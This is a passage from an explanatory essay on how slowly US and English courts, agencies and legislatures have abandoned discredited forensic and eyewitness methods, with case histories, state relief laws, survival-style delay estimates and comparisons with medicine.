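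Acting early had drawbacks, though probably modest ones. Departments retrained officers for a change with no clear benefit, and some told the survey team they now got fewer identifications. Laws have made the change harder to reverse. North Carolina wrote sequential presentation into a statute in 2007, so its police can't simply follow newer research. 12% of departments said their state requires the method, and another 35% said theirs recommends it. Advice to use "double-blind sequential" line-ups also led some officers to think the two go together, so a department that gives up sequential presentation may drop double-blind administration, which has much better support.

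Waiting for scientists to agree would have done more harm than acting early, because the other reforms introduced with the sequential rule have held up: warnings, fillers and officers who don't know which person is the suspect. The case for recording a witness's confidence has become stronger. Experts once thought confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, but *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that it can be very informative if officers ask about it at the first, properly run line-up. The New Jersey judges left room for corrections of this kind by letting police adopt new methods once scientists generally accept them.

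### England's faster route

England dealt with the same problem much sooner, by asking less of the police. In the early 1970s it emerged that Luke Dougherty and Laszlo Virag had gone to prison because witnesses mistook them for other men. The government appointed a committee under Lord Devlin, a retired senior judge. The committee found that identification was the only evidence in 347 prosecutions in 1973, and that juries convicted in 74% of them. In April 1976 it proposed that juries should not ordinarily convict on such evidence alone.

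The Court of Appeal responded that July in *R v Turnbull*, which lawyers usually date to 1977 because it was published in that year's law reports. Instead of adopting Devlin's rule, the court required trial judges to warn jurors of a special need for caution when a case depends on a disputed identification, and to explain that a convincing witness can be mistaken. If the identification is poor and nothing else supports it, the judge must stop the case. A year later, the US Supreme Court in *Manson* counted a witness's certainty in favour of admitting the identification.

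The ruling took a few months because one court could bind every criminal trial judge in England and Wales, and because a new speech to the jury is easy to introduce. The judges relied on known miscarriages of justice and their own experience rather than waiting for laboratory research. Detailed rules for police line-ups came only with a code under a 1984 statute. British police now show the faces one at a time and do not ask witnesses how confident they are. Discover reports that American-style line-ups may be more reliable, possibly for those reasons, though Mickes, who has compared the two systems, thinks it is too early to say.

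## Reopening old convictions after the science changed

New line-up rules protect people not yet arrested but do little for those already in prison. A prisoner whose jury heard bite-mark or burn-pattern evidence needs a court to reopen the case. Until 2013, no state had a law written specifically for reopening such cases.

### Deadlines, new evidence and the missing right

In Oregon, a prisoner has two years after his appeals end to ask for post-conviction relief, unless he could not reasonably have raised the grounds sooner. Federal law gives state prisoners one year, also with an exception for facts they could not have found earlier. These limits suit complaints such as a defence lawyer sleeping through the trial, which the prisoner knows about at once. Scientific findings that discredit the evidence take longer to emerge. Under the two-year rule, a man whose appeal ended in 1993 would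 have run out of time in 1995, fourteen years before the National Academies report.

A prisoner who got past the deadline through an exception still needed a recognised ground for relief. The Forensic Justice Project (2026), a legal charity in Portland, told Oregon lawmakers that the state's courts reopened cases over constitutional violations, such as an incompetent lawyer or official misconduct, and over new DNA evidence. A prisoner had no ground to plead if both lawyers had done their jobs and scientists had since rejected the expert's method. The charity had clients who couldn't use the routes back to court that critics of the reform pointed to.

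Many states also allow a new trial when evidence turns up late, but an Ohio case shows how narrowly judges can read that rule. In 1986 three judges convicted Danny Hill of murdering a 12-year-old boy, Raymond Fife, and sentenced him to death. A dentist had testified that Hill's teeth made a mark on the body. Hill later asked for a new trial because the dentists' board had changed its rules on bite marks in 2013 and 2016. The judge ruled that "newly discovered" evidence must have existed at the time of the trial without the defendant knowing about it. The board's new rules did not exist in 1986, so they didn't qualify. Criticism of bite marks from before the trial would have qualified, but Hill would have had to explain why his lawyers had not found it in time.

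A state prisoner can also ask a federal court to review the conviction, but Congress restricted this in 1996. To raise a new claim based on new facts, a prisoner who has already brought one federal challenge must also show that he could not have discovered those facts earlier through diligent work. He must also offer clear and convincing evidence that, but for a constitutional error, no reasonable judge or jury would have found him guilty.

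It is unclear whether a conviction based on discredited science violates the Constitution. The US Supreme Court has never held that innocence alone entitles a state prisoner to federal relief, or that a conviction becomes unconstitutional when scientists later reject the expert's method. A prisoner can win if prosecutors knew or should have known that testimony was false, which is how John Ausby won his hair case in 2019. But most dentists and prosecutors believed what they told juries. In 2015 the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania upheld Han Tak Lee's release because discredited fire testimony had made his whole trial unfair, and the next year the court covering California accepted a similar argument in principle. The Eighth and Tenth Circuits, which cover much of the middle of the country, have been less receptive to this argument.

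### The argument for finality

Hill's later appeals are a good test of the principle because he had already had so many. *In re Hill* (2023), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, recounts 37 years of challenges. Ohio's courts upheld the conviction on appeal and refused relief afterwards. A panel of three federal judges twice overturned the death sentence on the ground of intellectual disability. The US Supreme Court undid the first ruling, and the full Sixth Circuit undid the second. Hill had already complained about the bite-mark evidence in his first federal petition in 1996. Several witnesses had placed him near the scene, and he had told police that he watched the attack. The Ohio judge who rejected his new evidence held a hearing first and saw "no probability" of a different verdict without the bite mark.

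In August 2023 the full court ruled, by 11 votes to 3, that Hill's new bite-mark petition was a repeat petition, so it had to meet the two extra requirements. The court said Congress intended these requirements to save judges' time, stop prisoners from raising claims one by one, and make state judgments final within a reasonable time.

These aims benefit victims' families and other prisoners as well as the courts. A retrial thirty years later is often less accurate than the first trial, and if the evidence is gone, a guilty person may go free without being retried. Science also keeps changing. If every revised guideline restarted the time limit for challenges, no conviction involving an expert would ever be final, and victims' families could expect hearings for the rest of their lives. Repeated challenges by one prisoner also leave judges less time to hear other prisoners' first challenges.

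This argument is persuasive for repeat claims where nothing has changed. It is weaker where the expert was wrong, because a jury that heard false bite mark evidence is also unreliable, even if the witnesses' memories were fresh. The one-challenge rule also assumes that the prisoner could have proved his claim the first time. Hill used his challenge in 1996, before the dentists' board had run its workshop and more than a decade before the Bushes tested bites on skin, so he had none left once he had evidence.

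In March 2025 the three judges who had dissented sat as a panel and let Hill file his petition. According to the Sixth Circuit's *In re Hill* (2025), five forensic scientists, including a former president of the dentists' board, now said that the mark was not a human bite. In 1986 even Hill's own expert had thought that either Hill or his co-defendant made it. The panel treated the new consensus as a new fact, which the Ohio judge had refused to do. The order is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges. Hill needed only a plausible case to get it, and a district judge then had to decide whether he met the requirements in full. In 2017 the Eighth Circuit gave a prisoner named Rhodes the same permission, based on medical articles from 2009 and 2011, but he then lost because he could not prove his innocence clearly enough.

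### Justice Sotomayor on Charles McCrory

In July 2024, the US Supreme Court declined to settle the constitutional question in the case of Charles McCrory, whom an Alabama jury had convicted in 1985 of murdering his wife. Richard Souviron, one of the dentists from the Bundy trial, had matched marks on her arm to McCrory's teeth, but he withdrew that testimony in 2019. Alabama's courts still refused a new trial because they did not think the withdrawal would have altered the verdict. Before the hearing on McCrory's claim, prosecutors had offered to release him if he pleaded guilty, but he refused and stayed in prison.

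Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the decision not to hear the case, because too few lower courts had considered whether the Constitution protects a prisoner in McCrory's position. In a separate statement, she wrote that hundreds or even thousands of innocent people might be in prison on science that experts now reject, and she urged legislators to give them a way back to court without waiting for the justices. Nobody has a count that could confirm her estimate. There are 125 known exonerations for hair comparison and at least 33 for bite marks, but these include only people who found a lawyer and new evidence. Her statement has no legal force. Legislation would still address part of the argument for keeping old verdicts final, because elected lawmakers can decide which ones deserve another look and set limits that judges applying the Constitution could not easily invent.

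### Texas: the first law and its results

Texas had done this eleven years earlier, after the case of Neal Robbins. A jury convicted him in 1999 of killing a toddler, based on a medical examiner's testimony that the child had suffocated. The examiner later said she could no longer tell how the child died. In 2011 the state's highest criminal court still denied Robbins relief, because nobody had proved her original testimony false. When he finally won, a judge wrote in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Robbins Concurring Opinion* (2014) that righting that wrong was "the tipping point" for the new law.

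The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344* took effect on September 1, 2013, after votes of 28–3 in the Senate and 143–0 in the House. Under it, a court may grant relief if the prisoner shows that:

- relevant scientific evidence exists now that he could not have found by the time of his trial with reasonable diligence
- a court would admit that evidence today
- a jury that heard it would, more likely than not, have declined to convict

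The judge must also consider whether the scientific knowledge or method has changed since the trial, which removes the obstacle Hill faced in Ohio. Under the current text, in FindLaw's *Procedure related to certain scientific evidence*, a change in the testifying expert's own knowledge also counts.

Steven Chaney, whose jury heard the one-in-a-million bite-mark claim in 1987, left prison in October 2015 after 28 years. The Texas court declared him innocent in December 2018. Few applicants have done as well. *An Unfulfilled Promise*, a study by the Texas Defender Service, whose lawyers represent people on death row, covers the 74 applications that courts decided between September 2013 and December 2023.

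| Applicants | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to death | 25 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 49 | 15 (31%) |
| All | 74 | 15 (20%) |

Texas, which has one of the country's largest prison systems, had 74 decisions on changed science in ten years, or about seven a year. If such cases were going to overwhelm the courts, it should have happened there.

Courts dismissed 28 of the applications on procedural grounds, and 23 of those came from people who were on death row or had no lawyer. Nineteen applicants represented themselves, and only one of them won. DNA evidence supported 43% of the claims but 73% of the successful ones. If each application made one main claim, about 11 of 32 DNA claims succeeded, compared with only 4 of the other 42. Texas already had a 2001 law on DNA testing after conviction, so prisoners without DNA evidence needed the 2013 law most.

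The Defender Service concluded that the court demands proof of innocence, although the statute requires only that a conviction would have been unlikely. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Reveals Texas Junk Science Statute Fails to Adequately Provide Relief*, 10 of the 15 successful applicants had also won an innocence claim or shown evidence of innocence. That is consistent with the Defender Service's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because people with strong evidence of innocence would win under either test. It is harder to explain why all 25 death-row applicants lost. If each had had the 31% chance that other applicants had, the probability of all 25 losing would have been about 1 in 9,000. Their cases may differ from the others, since many had filed earlier applications and Texas restricts later ones. Even so, the law is failing prisoners who face execution,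 for whom a mistake matters most.

Robert Roberson is one of the death-row prisoners whose claims failed. A jury convicted him in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki, after doctors testified that only violent shaking or a blow could explain her condition. Three experts who later reviewed the records concluded that she died of severe pneumonia that led to sepsis. Paediatricians' organisations still defend the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome, so opinion has shifted less than it has on bite marks. The state's highest criminal court stopped his execution in 2016 so that the trial court could consider the new science, then rejected his claim in 2023.

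Roberson has since survived two more execution dates, in October 2024 and October 2025. The Texas court halted the second and told the trial court in Anderson County to reconsider his case, because the Texas court had granted Andrew Roark a new trial in a similar one. KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reported in June 2026 that the state had missed its deadline for written arguments and asked for more time. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reported that his lawyers were still trying to schedule a hearing on December 4, 2026.

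In a sharply divided September decision, the same court also rejected a trial judge's finding that Melissa Lucio, on death row for 18 years over her daughter's death, was innocent (Vertuno, 2026, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*).

### California and the states that followed

California changed its law because of the case of William Richards, who was convicted in 1997 of murdering his wife, who died in 1993. Earlier juries had failed to agree on a verdict. The 1997 jury was the first to hear a dentist testify that a mark on her hand matched an unusual feature of Richards's teeth. The dentist later withdrew that opinion, but in 2012 the California Supreme Court ruled against Richards, 4–3, reasoning that an expert's honest opinion does not become "false evidence" merely because the expert abandons it.

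Legislators rewrote the definition in 2014, and since January 2015 false evidence in California has included an expert opinion that the expert has repudiated or that later research has undermined. The prisoner must also show a reasonable probability that the outcome would have been different without it. The same court unanimously threw out Richards's conviction in May 2016. Since 2022, a further change has allowed relief when a significant dispute among experts has developed in the prisoner's favour, if it would probably have changed the outcome.

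In 2018 and 2019, Connecticut, Michigan, Nevada and Wyoming changed their statutes or court rules to allow challenges to convictions based on new scientific evidence. In 2021, Louisiana passed a law on claims of innocence. By early 2026, the Forensic Justice Project counted seven states with this kind of review. The legal tests vary a good deal from state to state.

| State | In force | What the prisoner must show | Years after the 2009 report |
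|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2013 | With the new science, a conviction would have been unlikely | 4.5 |
| California | January 2015 | The expert's opinion is now repudiated or undermined, and there is a reasonable probability that it mattered | 6 |
| Louisiana | 2021 | Clear and convincing evidence of innocence | 12 |
| Oregon | April 2026 | The conviction rested substantially on one of three named methods, and there is a reasonable probability that it mattered | 17 |

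Suppose a judge thinks a jury that never heard the bite mark evidence would have had a 30% chance of acquitting the prisoner. He would lose in Texas, which requires a better than even chance of acquittal, and would certainly lose in Louisiana. He might well win in California or Oregon, which use a "reasonable probability" standard. Courts usually take that to mean enough doubt to undermine confidence in the verdict, even if a conviction was still more likely.

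### Oregon names the methods

Oregon's law is the only one of the four that specifies in advance which methods are discredited. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1515* (2026) lists hair microscopy, bite-mark analysis and comparative bullet-lead analysis. A prisoner therefore doesn't need to hire experts to prove that the method fails. If he shows that it contributed enough to his conviction, the court must order a new trial on all charges. Someone who pleaded guilty can win by showing that he knew about the expert's evidence and that it was a material factor in his decision. As introduced, the bill also covered people who had confessed, who had finished their sentences, or whose lawyers never objected at trial.

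*A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026) at one point dates the law to 2025, but senators had only heard a related bill that year. *SB 1515 B Staff Measure Summary* (Fender-Sosa, 2026) records a 7–0 committee vote on the amended bill on March 3, 2026. The Senate had passed an earlier version 28–1. Some prosecutors wanted to exclude guilty pleas, but the Forensic Justice Project replied that nearly a quarter of known exonerated people had pleaded guilty.

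The law sets tight limits to address the worry about endless litigation. Prisoners whose appeals had already ended have two years to file, and the whole procedure expires on January 2, 2031. The law does not cover arson or firearms evidence. As introduced, it also covered hair testimony only if the expert had made one of the three errors that the FBI's reviewers looked for. That version would not help a prisoner whose jury heard that a hair was merely "consistent with" his, although juries have convicted innocent people after hearing testimony that cautious.

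### Robert Lyons, 1989 to 2026

Lori Stabenow died in a Eugene motel in September 1989. Police found Robert Lyons's wallet in her room and arrested him that day. He said he had found her on the floor, assumed she was drunk and lifted her onto the bed. A local dentist with no forensic training made models of Lyons's teeth and, according to Lyons's current lawyers, pressed them onto the marks on Stabenow's body, which may have changed the marks. At the 1990 trial, forensic dentist Lowell Levine told jurors he had no doubt that some of the marks matched Lyons's teeth. Lyons received life without parole. His appeal, which he lost in 1993, did not challenge the bite-mark evidence.

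The Forensic Justice Project filed a petition for Lyons in 2024, and the state's lawyers disputed it. After Senate Bill 1515 took effect in April 2026, they agreed that the court had to vacate his conviction, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. A judge did so on June 16, in the first such order under the law, and Lyons left jail on July 17.

Lyons still faces the original charges. Besides the wallet, prosecutors have his DNA from one of the victim's fingernails, though investigators found none of her blood on his clothes. The district attorney told Wilson that important witnesses had died, retired or become hard to find, as defenders of finality predict. But lost evidence can hurt a defendant too. In October 2026, Lyons's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the destruction of evidence had violated his rights (Adame, 2026, *Former detective disputes allegation of 'investigative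 misconduct' in bite-mark evidence murder case*). The original lead detective remains convinced that Lyons is guilty.

### Jimmie Duncan, 1993 to 2026

In 1998 a Louisiana jury convicted Jimmie Duncan of murdering his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux, who had died in 1993, and he went to death row. Michael West, the dentist whose testimony had helped convict Kennedy Brewer in Mississippi, and the pathologist Steven Hayne had linked marks on Haley's body to Duncan's teeth. Webster (2026), in *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*, counts Duncan as the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction involving the pair.

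Duncan had to satisfy Louisiana's 2021 law, the most demanding of the four tests. His lawyers at BCLP spent ten years gathering evidence that the child had drowned by accident (BCLP, 2026). In April 2025 Judge Alvin Sharp found him innocent and vacated the conviction (Death Penalty Information Center, *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court's Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding*, 2026). Duncan left prison on bail that November.

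The state appealed, and on June 29, 2026 all seven justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld Sharp's ruling. The court had never applied the 2021 law before, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* (Reutter, 2026). The justices concluded that "no rational juror" would convict on this science today, Finn reports. Chief Justice John Weimer compared the evidence to that of a witch trial.

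Duncan's years in prison can be divided at the National Academies report of February 2009, as can Lyons's.

| | Robert Lyons | Jimmie Duncan |
|---|---|---|
| Time behind bars | Nearly 37 years from arrest | 27 years on death row |
| Before the 2009 report | About 19 years | About 10 years |
| After the 2009 report | 17 years 5 months | 16 years 9 months |
| From the relief law to the first order vacating the conviction | About 2 months | About 4 years |

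Only the years after the report count toward the law's delay in responding to it. For Lyons, nearly all of that time passed before Oregon had a law he could use. Louisiana passed its law twelve years after the report, and Duncan won under it four years later.

The district attorney has said he intends to retry Duncan and, according to Webster and Flynn (2026) in *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man*, has until June 2027 to decide.

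## The delays compared

Texas gave prisoners a way to challenge old convictions in court four years after the 2009 National Academies report, while Oregon took 17 years. Because the delay depends on the state, comparing methods requires one rule for choosing dates. The table below uses the date a milestone was first reached anywhere in the United States, such as the first appeal court ruling to limit the evidence or the first state law, which makes each delay as short as the record allows. The agency milestone is stricter and counts only when the bodies that use a method have stopped using it, because a method that one police department drops is still in use elsewhere.

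The first number in brackets is the delay in years from the first failed test, and the second is the delay from the first authoritative report. Both are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by almost a year. A plus sign marks an ongoing delay, counted to December 2026.

| Method | First failed test | First authoritative report | Agencies stop | Professional standard changes | Appeal court excludes or limits | Review of old cases starts | Legal route to relief |
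|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet lead | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 (3; 1) | No outside profession | 2005 (3; 1) | 2007 (5; 3) | 2013 (11; 9) |
| Hair | 2002 | 2009 | Not yet (24+; 17+) | 2012 (10; 3) | Not yet (24+; 17+) | 2012 (10; 3) | 2013 (11; 4) |
| Arson | 1991 | 1992 | Not yet (35+; 34+) | 1992 (1; 0) | 1997 (6; 5) | 2012 (21; 20) | 2013 (22; 21) |
| Bite marks | 1999 | 2009 | Not yet (27+; 17+) | 2016 (17; 7) | Not yet (27+; 17+) | Not yet (27+; 17+) | 2013 (14; 4) |
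| Eyewitness procedure | 1980 | 1998 | Not yet (46+; 28+) | 1999 (19; 1) | 2011 (31; 13) | Not yet (46+; 28+) | Not yet (46+; 28+) |

Nine of the 24 delays have not ended. The authoritative report came 1 to 18 years after the first failed test, with a median of 7 years.

### Dates open to argument

Several of these entries depend on a judgement that another reader could make differently. For bullet lead, the 2002 test is a study of smelters' production records by two metallurgists, William Tobin and Erik Randich. Science News' *Forensics on Trial* reports that they found matching compositions in different pots of lead and varying compositions within a single pot. But the FBI could have seen the problem earlier. According to NAPCO's *When Must Lawyers Learn Science?*, a 1991 report by an FBI examiner described bullets made 15 months apart with identical composition.

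Judges have disagreed about what people should have concluded from that 1991 report. Maryland's highest court granted James Kulbicki a new trial because his lawyer had not found the report before his 1995 trial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Maryland v. Kulbicki* (2015), noting that the report itself had called the method valid and useful. Similarly, the table starts from 2002 because the report's own author did not treat its result as a failure. Starting in 1991 would lengthen the FBI's delay in stopping from 3 years to 14.

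The court date for bullet lead is also debatable. The 2005 New Jersey ruling gave Michael Behn a new trial because of newly discovered evidence. A strict reader might instead use 2006, when the Maryland Court of Appeals held in *Clemons v. State* that an examiner's conclusions about the source of a bullet failed the Frye test. But the Supreme Court wrote in *Kulbicki* that courts regularly admitted the evidence until 2003, so the first refusal may have come before either ruling. The delay from the 2002 test could therefore be 1 to 4 years.

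Hair comparison has no court date because the early rulings against it did not last or did not go far. A federal judge in Oklahoma found in 1995 that hair testimony met none of the Daubert requirements, but an appeal court reversed on that issue in 1997, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. The appeal judges held that Daubert does not apply when a prisoner challenges an old conviction, and that the prisoner must show a violation of due process instead. *Microscopic Hair Comparisons* (Giannelli, 2010) quotes a later decision that the "overwhelming majority of courts" had found hair evidence admissible. The FBI's practice is also a close call, but the FBI has not stopped, because it still uses the microscope before DNA testing.

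The bite-mark entry is the least certain of those for reviews of old cases. No authority is known to have published a systematic review, but a small state review could easily have gone unnoticed. If one began in 2016, for example, the delay from the 1999 workshop would be 17 years instead of 27 or more.

The relief column counts only laws written for discredited science, so it uses the 2013 Texas law for every method except line-ups. Line-ups are the exception because the Texas law grew out of an expert's mistake and Oregon's list of methods omits eyewitnesses. Some prisoners had other routes. Behn won under ordinary rules on new evidence in 2005, and a Maryland prisoner challenged his bullet-lead evidence in January 2012 under that state's writ of actual innocence, according to the Maryland Judiciary. Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Hair Microscopy* (2018), a guide for Massachusetts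 defence lawyers, suggests arguing that the change in hair science is new evidence, that the trial lawyer should have known about the flaws, or that the testimony made the trial unfair. These arguments don't require a new statute, but each depends on persuading a judge to extend a rule written for other problems.

### Typical delays

With five cases, the median is the third-shortest delay. An unfinished delay can still be ranked if it is already longer than the others. Otherwise, the median is known only as a range. There are four cases for professional standards, so their median is the average of the middle two.

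| Milestone | Median years from first failed test | Median years from first report |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies stop | At least 27 | At least 17 |
| Professional standard changes | 13.5 | 2 |
| Appeal court excludes or limits | 24 to 31 | 13 |
| Review of old cases starts | 21 | 17 to 20 |
| Legal route to relief | 14 | 9 |

Professions rewrote their standards fastest, but the 2-year median understates how long they took. It includes arson investigation, where the 1992 guide was both the first authoritative report and the new standard, so the delay is zero by definition. Without arson, the median delay from report to new standard is 3 years.

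Statisticians usually handle unfinished delays with the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It gives S(t), the share of cases still waiting after t years, as a product:

S(t) = product of (1 − events/cases still at risk)

An event is a case reaching the milestone. The product has one factor for each year up to t in which that happened. A case is "at risk" in a given year if it has not reached the milestone before then and its record runs at least that long. An unfinished case therefore counts only until its record ends, which avoids having to guess its outcome.

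For appeal courts, counted from the first failed test, the calculation goes like this:

| Years since the test | What happens | Cases still at risk | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Courts act on bullet lead | 5 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Courts act on arson | 4 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| 24 | The record for hair ends, unfinished | 3 | None | 0.6 |
| 27 | The record for bite marks ends, unfinished | 2 | None | 0.6 |
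| 31 | Courts act on eyewitness procedure | 1 | 1 − 1/1 = 0 | 0 |

An estimated 40% of methods meet an adverse appeal ruling within six years, and no more do for the next quarter of a century. The estimated share without a ruling falls to zero at 31 years only because one case was left by then. When New Jersey's judges ruled against that method, the formula treated every method as certain to reach the milestone eventually, though hair and bite marks have not done so yet. The estimate is not very reliable after about 27 years.

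The start date for bullet lead is arguable. Moving it back to 1991 lengthens the court delay to 14 years. It also lowers the share of methods that courts limited within ten years from 40% to 20%, because one of the five methods no longer counts.

### A yearly rate

A simpler method divides the number of events by the total years the cases spent waiting. For appeal courts, counted from the first failed test, the waits add up to 3 + 24 + 6 + 27 + 31 = 91 years. Three events in 91 years is a rate of about 0.033 a year. If the rate never changes, the chance that a court acts within t years is 1 − exp(−rate × t). For ten years that is 1 − exp(−0.33), or 28%.

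The same calculation with the other start date gives 3 events in 53 years, about 5.7% a year, and a ten-year chance of 43%.

| Milestone | Yearly rate from first failed test | Chance within 10 years | Yearly rate from first report | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies stop | 1 ÷ 135 = 0.7% | 7% | 1 ÷ 97 = 1.0% | 10% |
| Professional standard changes | 4 ÷ 47 = 8.5% | 57% | 4 ÷ 11 = 36% | 97% |
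| Appeal court excludes or limits | 3 ÷ 91 = 3.3% | 28% | 3 ÷ 53 = 5.7% | 43% |
| Review of old cases starts | 3 ÷ 109 = 2.8% | 24% | 3 ÷ 71 = 4.2% | 34% |
| Legal route to relief | 4 ÷ 104 = 3.8% | 32% | 4 ÷ 66 = 6.1% | 45% |

Changing the start date raises the ten-year chance most for professional standards, from 57% to 97%. For courts, reviews and relief laws, the increase is 10 to 15 percentage points.

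The small number of events creates more uncertainty than the choice of start date. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the court rate runs from about 0.7% to 9.6% a year, so the ten-year chance could be anywhere from 7% to 62%. Any use of the 28% estimate should include that range.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the first six years after a failed test, courts acted twice in a combined 27 years of waiting across the five methods, or 7.4% a year. After that, they acted once in a combined 64 years, or 1.6% a year. With so few events, the difference could be luck. But the rate would also fall if some methods were easier for judges to drop, because those would leave the pool early. For a method that has already survived ten years of criticism in court, the lower rate is probably the better guide.

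### What the quick changes had in common

Four explanations for a short delay come up repeatedly in these cases: one body controls the method, a better substitute exists, the change affects only future cases, and the people harmed by the evidence can pay for experts.

Control by one body is the best-supported explanation for the shorter delays. The FBI ended bullet-lead analysis within 19 months of the outside report. Within a year of that decision it stopped analysing gunshot residue, after tests found hundreds of particles consistent with residue in several areas of its laboratory. The FBI said it wanted the resources for terrorism work, according to The Baltimore Sun (2012). New Jersey's attorney general was able to rewrite line-up rules for the whole state three years after the psychologists' white paper, while half the states still had no line-up law 25 years later. In England, within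 months of an official report, one court changed what every criminal jury hears.

Hair comparison fits this pattern less well. The FBI controlled what its own examiners said in court, but it did not agree on written limits until 27 years after its senior examiners accepted that a hair could not identify one person. So a single body in control can act quickly, but may not want to. Bullet lead analysis was also easy to give up because the FBI rarely used it, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of control from the effect of how easy the method was to give up.

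The availability of a better substitute explains only some of the delays. The FBI turned to DNA testing for hair as soon as the test was practical, but it dropped bullet-lead analysis without any replacement. Police were slow to change line-ups even though, from the early 1980s, they could have given witnesses a warning or chosen better fillers at almost no cost.

Changes that apply only to future cases tend to come sooner than reviews of old ones. The FBI stopped testing bullet lead two years before it started reviewing old testimony, and fire investigators had a new guide 20 years before Texas began its review. Half the states have new line-up rules, but there has been no organised review of old identifications. Reviews are harder because someone has to find records and defendants, and may have to undo a verdict.

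Hair and bite-mark comparison are the two exceptions to this pattern. The hair review began in the same year as the agreement on wording, because the same exonerations and negotiation produced both. Texas's relief law came three years before the dentists stopped naming individual biters, because legislators had written it with other evidence in mind.

The ability to pay for experts explains differences within a forensic method better than differences between methods. Courts applied the fire investigation guide to insurance and product claims well before they applied it consistently to arson prosecutions. Bullet lead is the exception. Michael Behn's lawyer could not find an expert in the 11 days between receiving the FBI's report and the trial, and the judge refused more time. His sister, a criminology teacher, then spent years researching the method. As Gallagher tells it, a former FBI employee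 sent her to Tobin, who became a consultant on the case and assembled the team behind the 2002 study. The family had no corporate budget, and it helped to produce the finding only because it reached one of the few people in the country who knew both the metal and the FBI.

This comparison is not a statistical test. If four features had nothing to do with speed and each occurred in just one of the five cases, the chance that at least one of them occurred in the fastest case would be 1 − (4/5)⁴, or 59%. A list of four plausible explanations will usually include one that seems to account for the fastest case. The argument that control by one body leads to faster action rests less on the five cases than on the mechanism and on gunshot residue, New Jersey and England, which are outside the main comparison.

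### How long medicine takes

Medicine has the largest body of research on how slowly findings change practice. Its most quoted result, that research takes 17 years to reach patients, is less well supported than its fame suggests. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traces the figure to a 2000 article by Balas and Boren, which had been cited 2,237 times by April 2025. Of the 135 recent papers it reviewed that cited the article, 77 did so for the 17-year figure.

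Balas and Boren reported 17 years as an average of earlier studies, which covered different specialties and defined reaching practice differently. In their own analysis of nine areas of medicine, use of a proven treatment grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of eligible patients would get it after 15.6 years (50 ÷ 3.2), with 6.3 years for the finding to reach reviews and textbooks and 9.3 more for it to reach half of practice. This estimate assumes steady growth and applies to medicine before 2000. It also measures how long medicine took to adopt useful treatments, whereas courts and laboratories had to abandon bad methods.

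Later work on adoption gives similar averages with a wide spread. *So what?* (2025) cites a study by Khan and colleagues of five cancer control practices, which took 15 years on average, ranging from 13 for doctors advising patients to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of English surgery, found no single lag. Surgeons and officials weighed new trials alongside other evidence and sometimes had plausible reasons not to follow one.

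Research on abandoning treatments is a closer match. *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments* (Coenen, de Wind and colleagues, 2022) followed five treatments for back pain through Dutch hospital records from 1991 to 2018. It measured the time from the first major review or guideline against each treatment until use had fallen by 84%, on the theory that the last 16% of clinicians are always slow. Discectomy for a narrowed spinal canal took 17 years, bed rest for ordinary back pain 18 and spinal fusion 19. Use of the other two, bed rest for a slipped disc and surgical pain relief, had not fallen that far by the end of the data. Use of surgical pain relief more than doubled in the years after the evidence came out, then fell.

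Doctors can also take up a treatment and then fail to drop it. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, studied strict control of blood sugar in intensive care, which an early trial had favoured and a large later one found harmful. According to the American College of Physicians' summary (2015), the share of patients under strict control rose by 1.7% per quarter after the first trial. After the second, dangerously low blood sugar became less common at once, but the share under strict control did not change. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, partly blame such persistence on stubborn defenders of established practices.

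Change can happen quickly when demand is urgent. Doctors in a nationwide health system adopted and dropped COVID-19 treatments rapidly, often before journals had published the results, according to *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics*.

The forensic medians from a failed test, mostly between 13 and 31 years, are in the same range as medicine's or somewhat longer, but the two fields' delays are measured to different end points. The Dutch study counted until most hospitals had changed, while the forensic table stops at the first court, the first state or the first revised guide. Only one forensic change can be measured in nearly the Dutch way. In 2011, 84% of American police departments said they warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent from a photo line-up. That change took at most 30 years from the experiment that showed why the warning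 was needed, and at most 13 from the 1998 white paper. The police look slower than Dutch hospitals on the first count and faster on the second. The second is the fairer comparison because the Dutch study counted from reviews and guidelines, but it covers the easiest of the line-up reforms and relies on what departments said about themselves.

### Using past cases to forecast

Reference-class forecasting turns such records into a prediction. A forecaster chooses a reference class of past cases, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new case in that distribution. The method is based on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people planning a project concentrate on its details and expect it to go smoothly. They called for an "outside view" that begins with what happened to similar projects. The American Planning Association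 endorsed the method in 2005. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presents its first practical use, on the costs of transport projects.

It is hard to decide which cases count as similar, and Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, report that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. A planner estimating the cost of a railway can look up the budgets and final costs of many finished railways. The reference class here has five cases, and there are several reasons to think even that count is too high.

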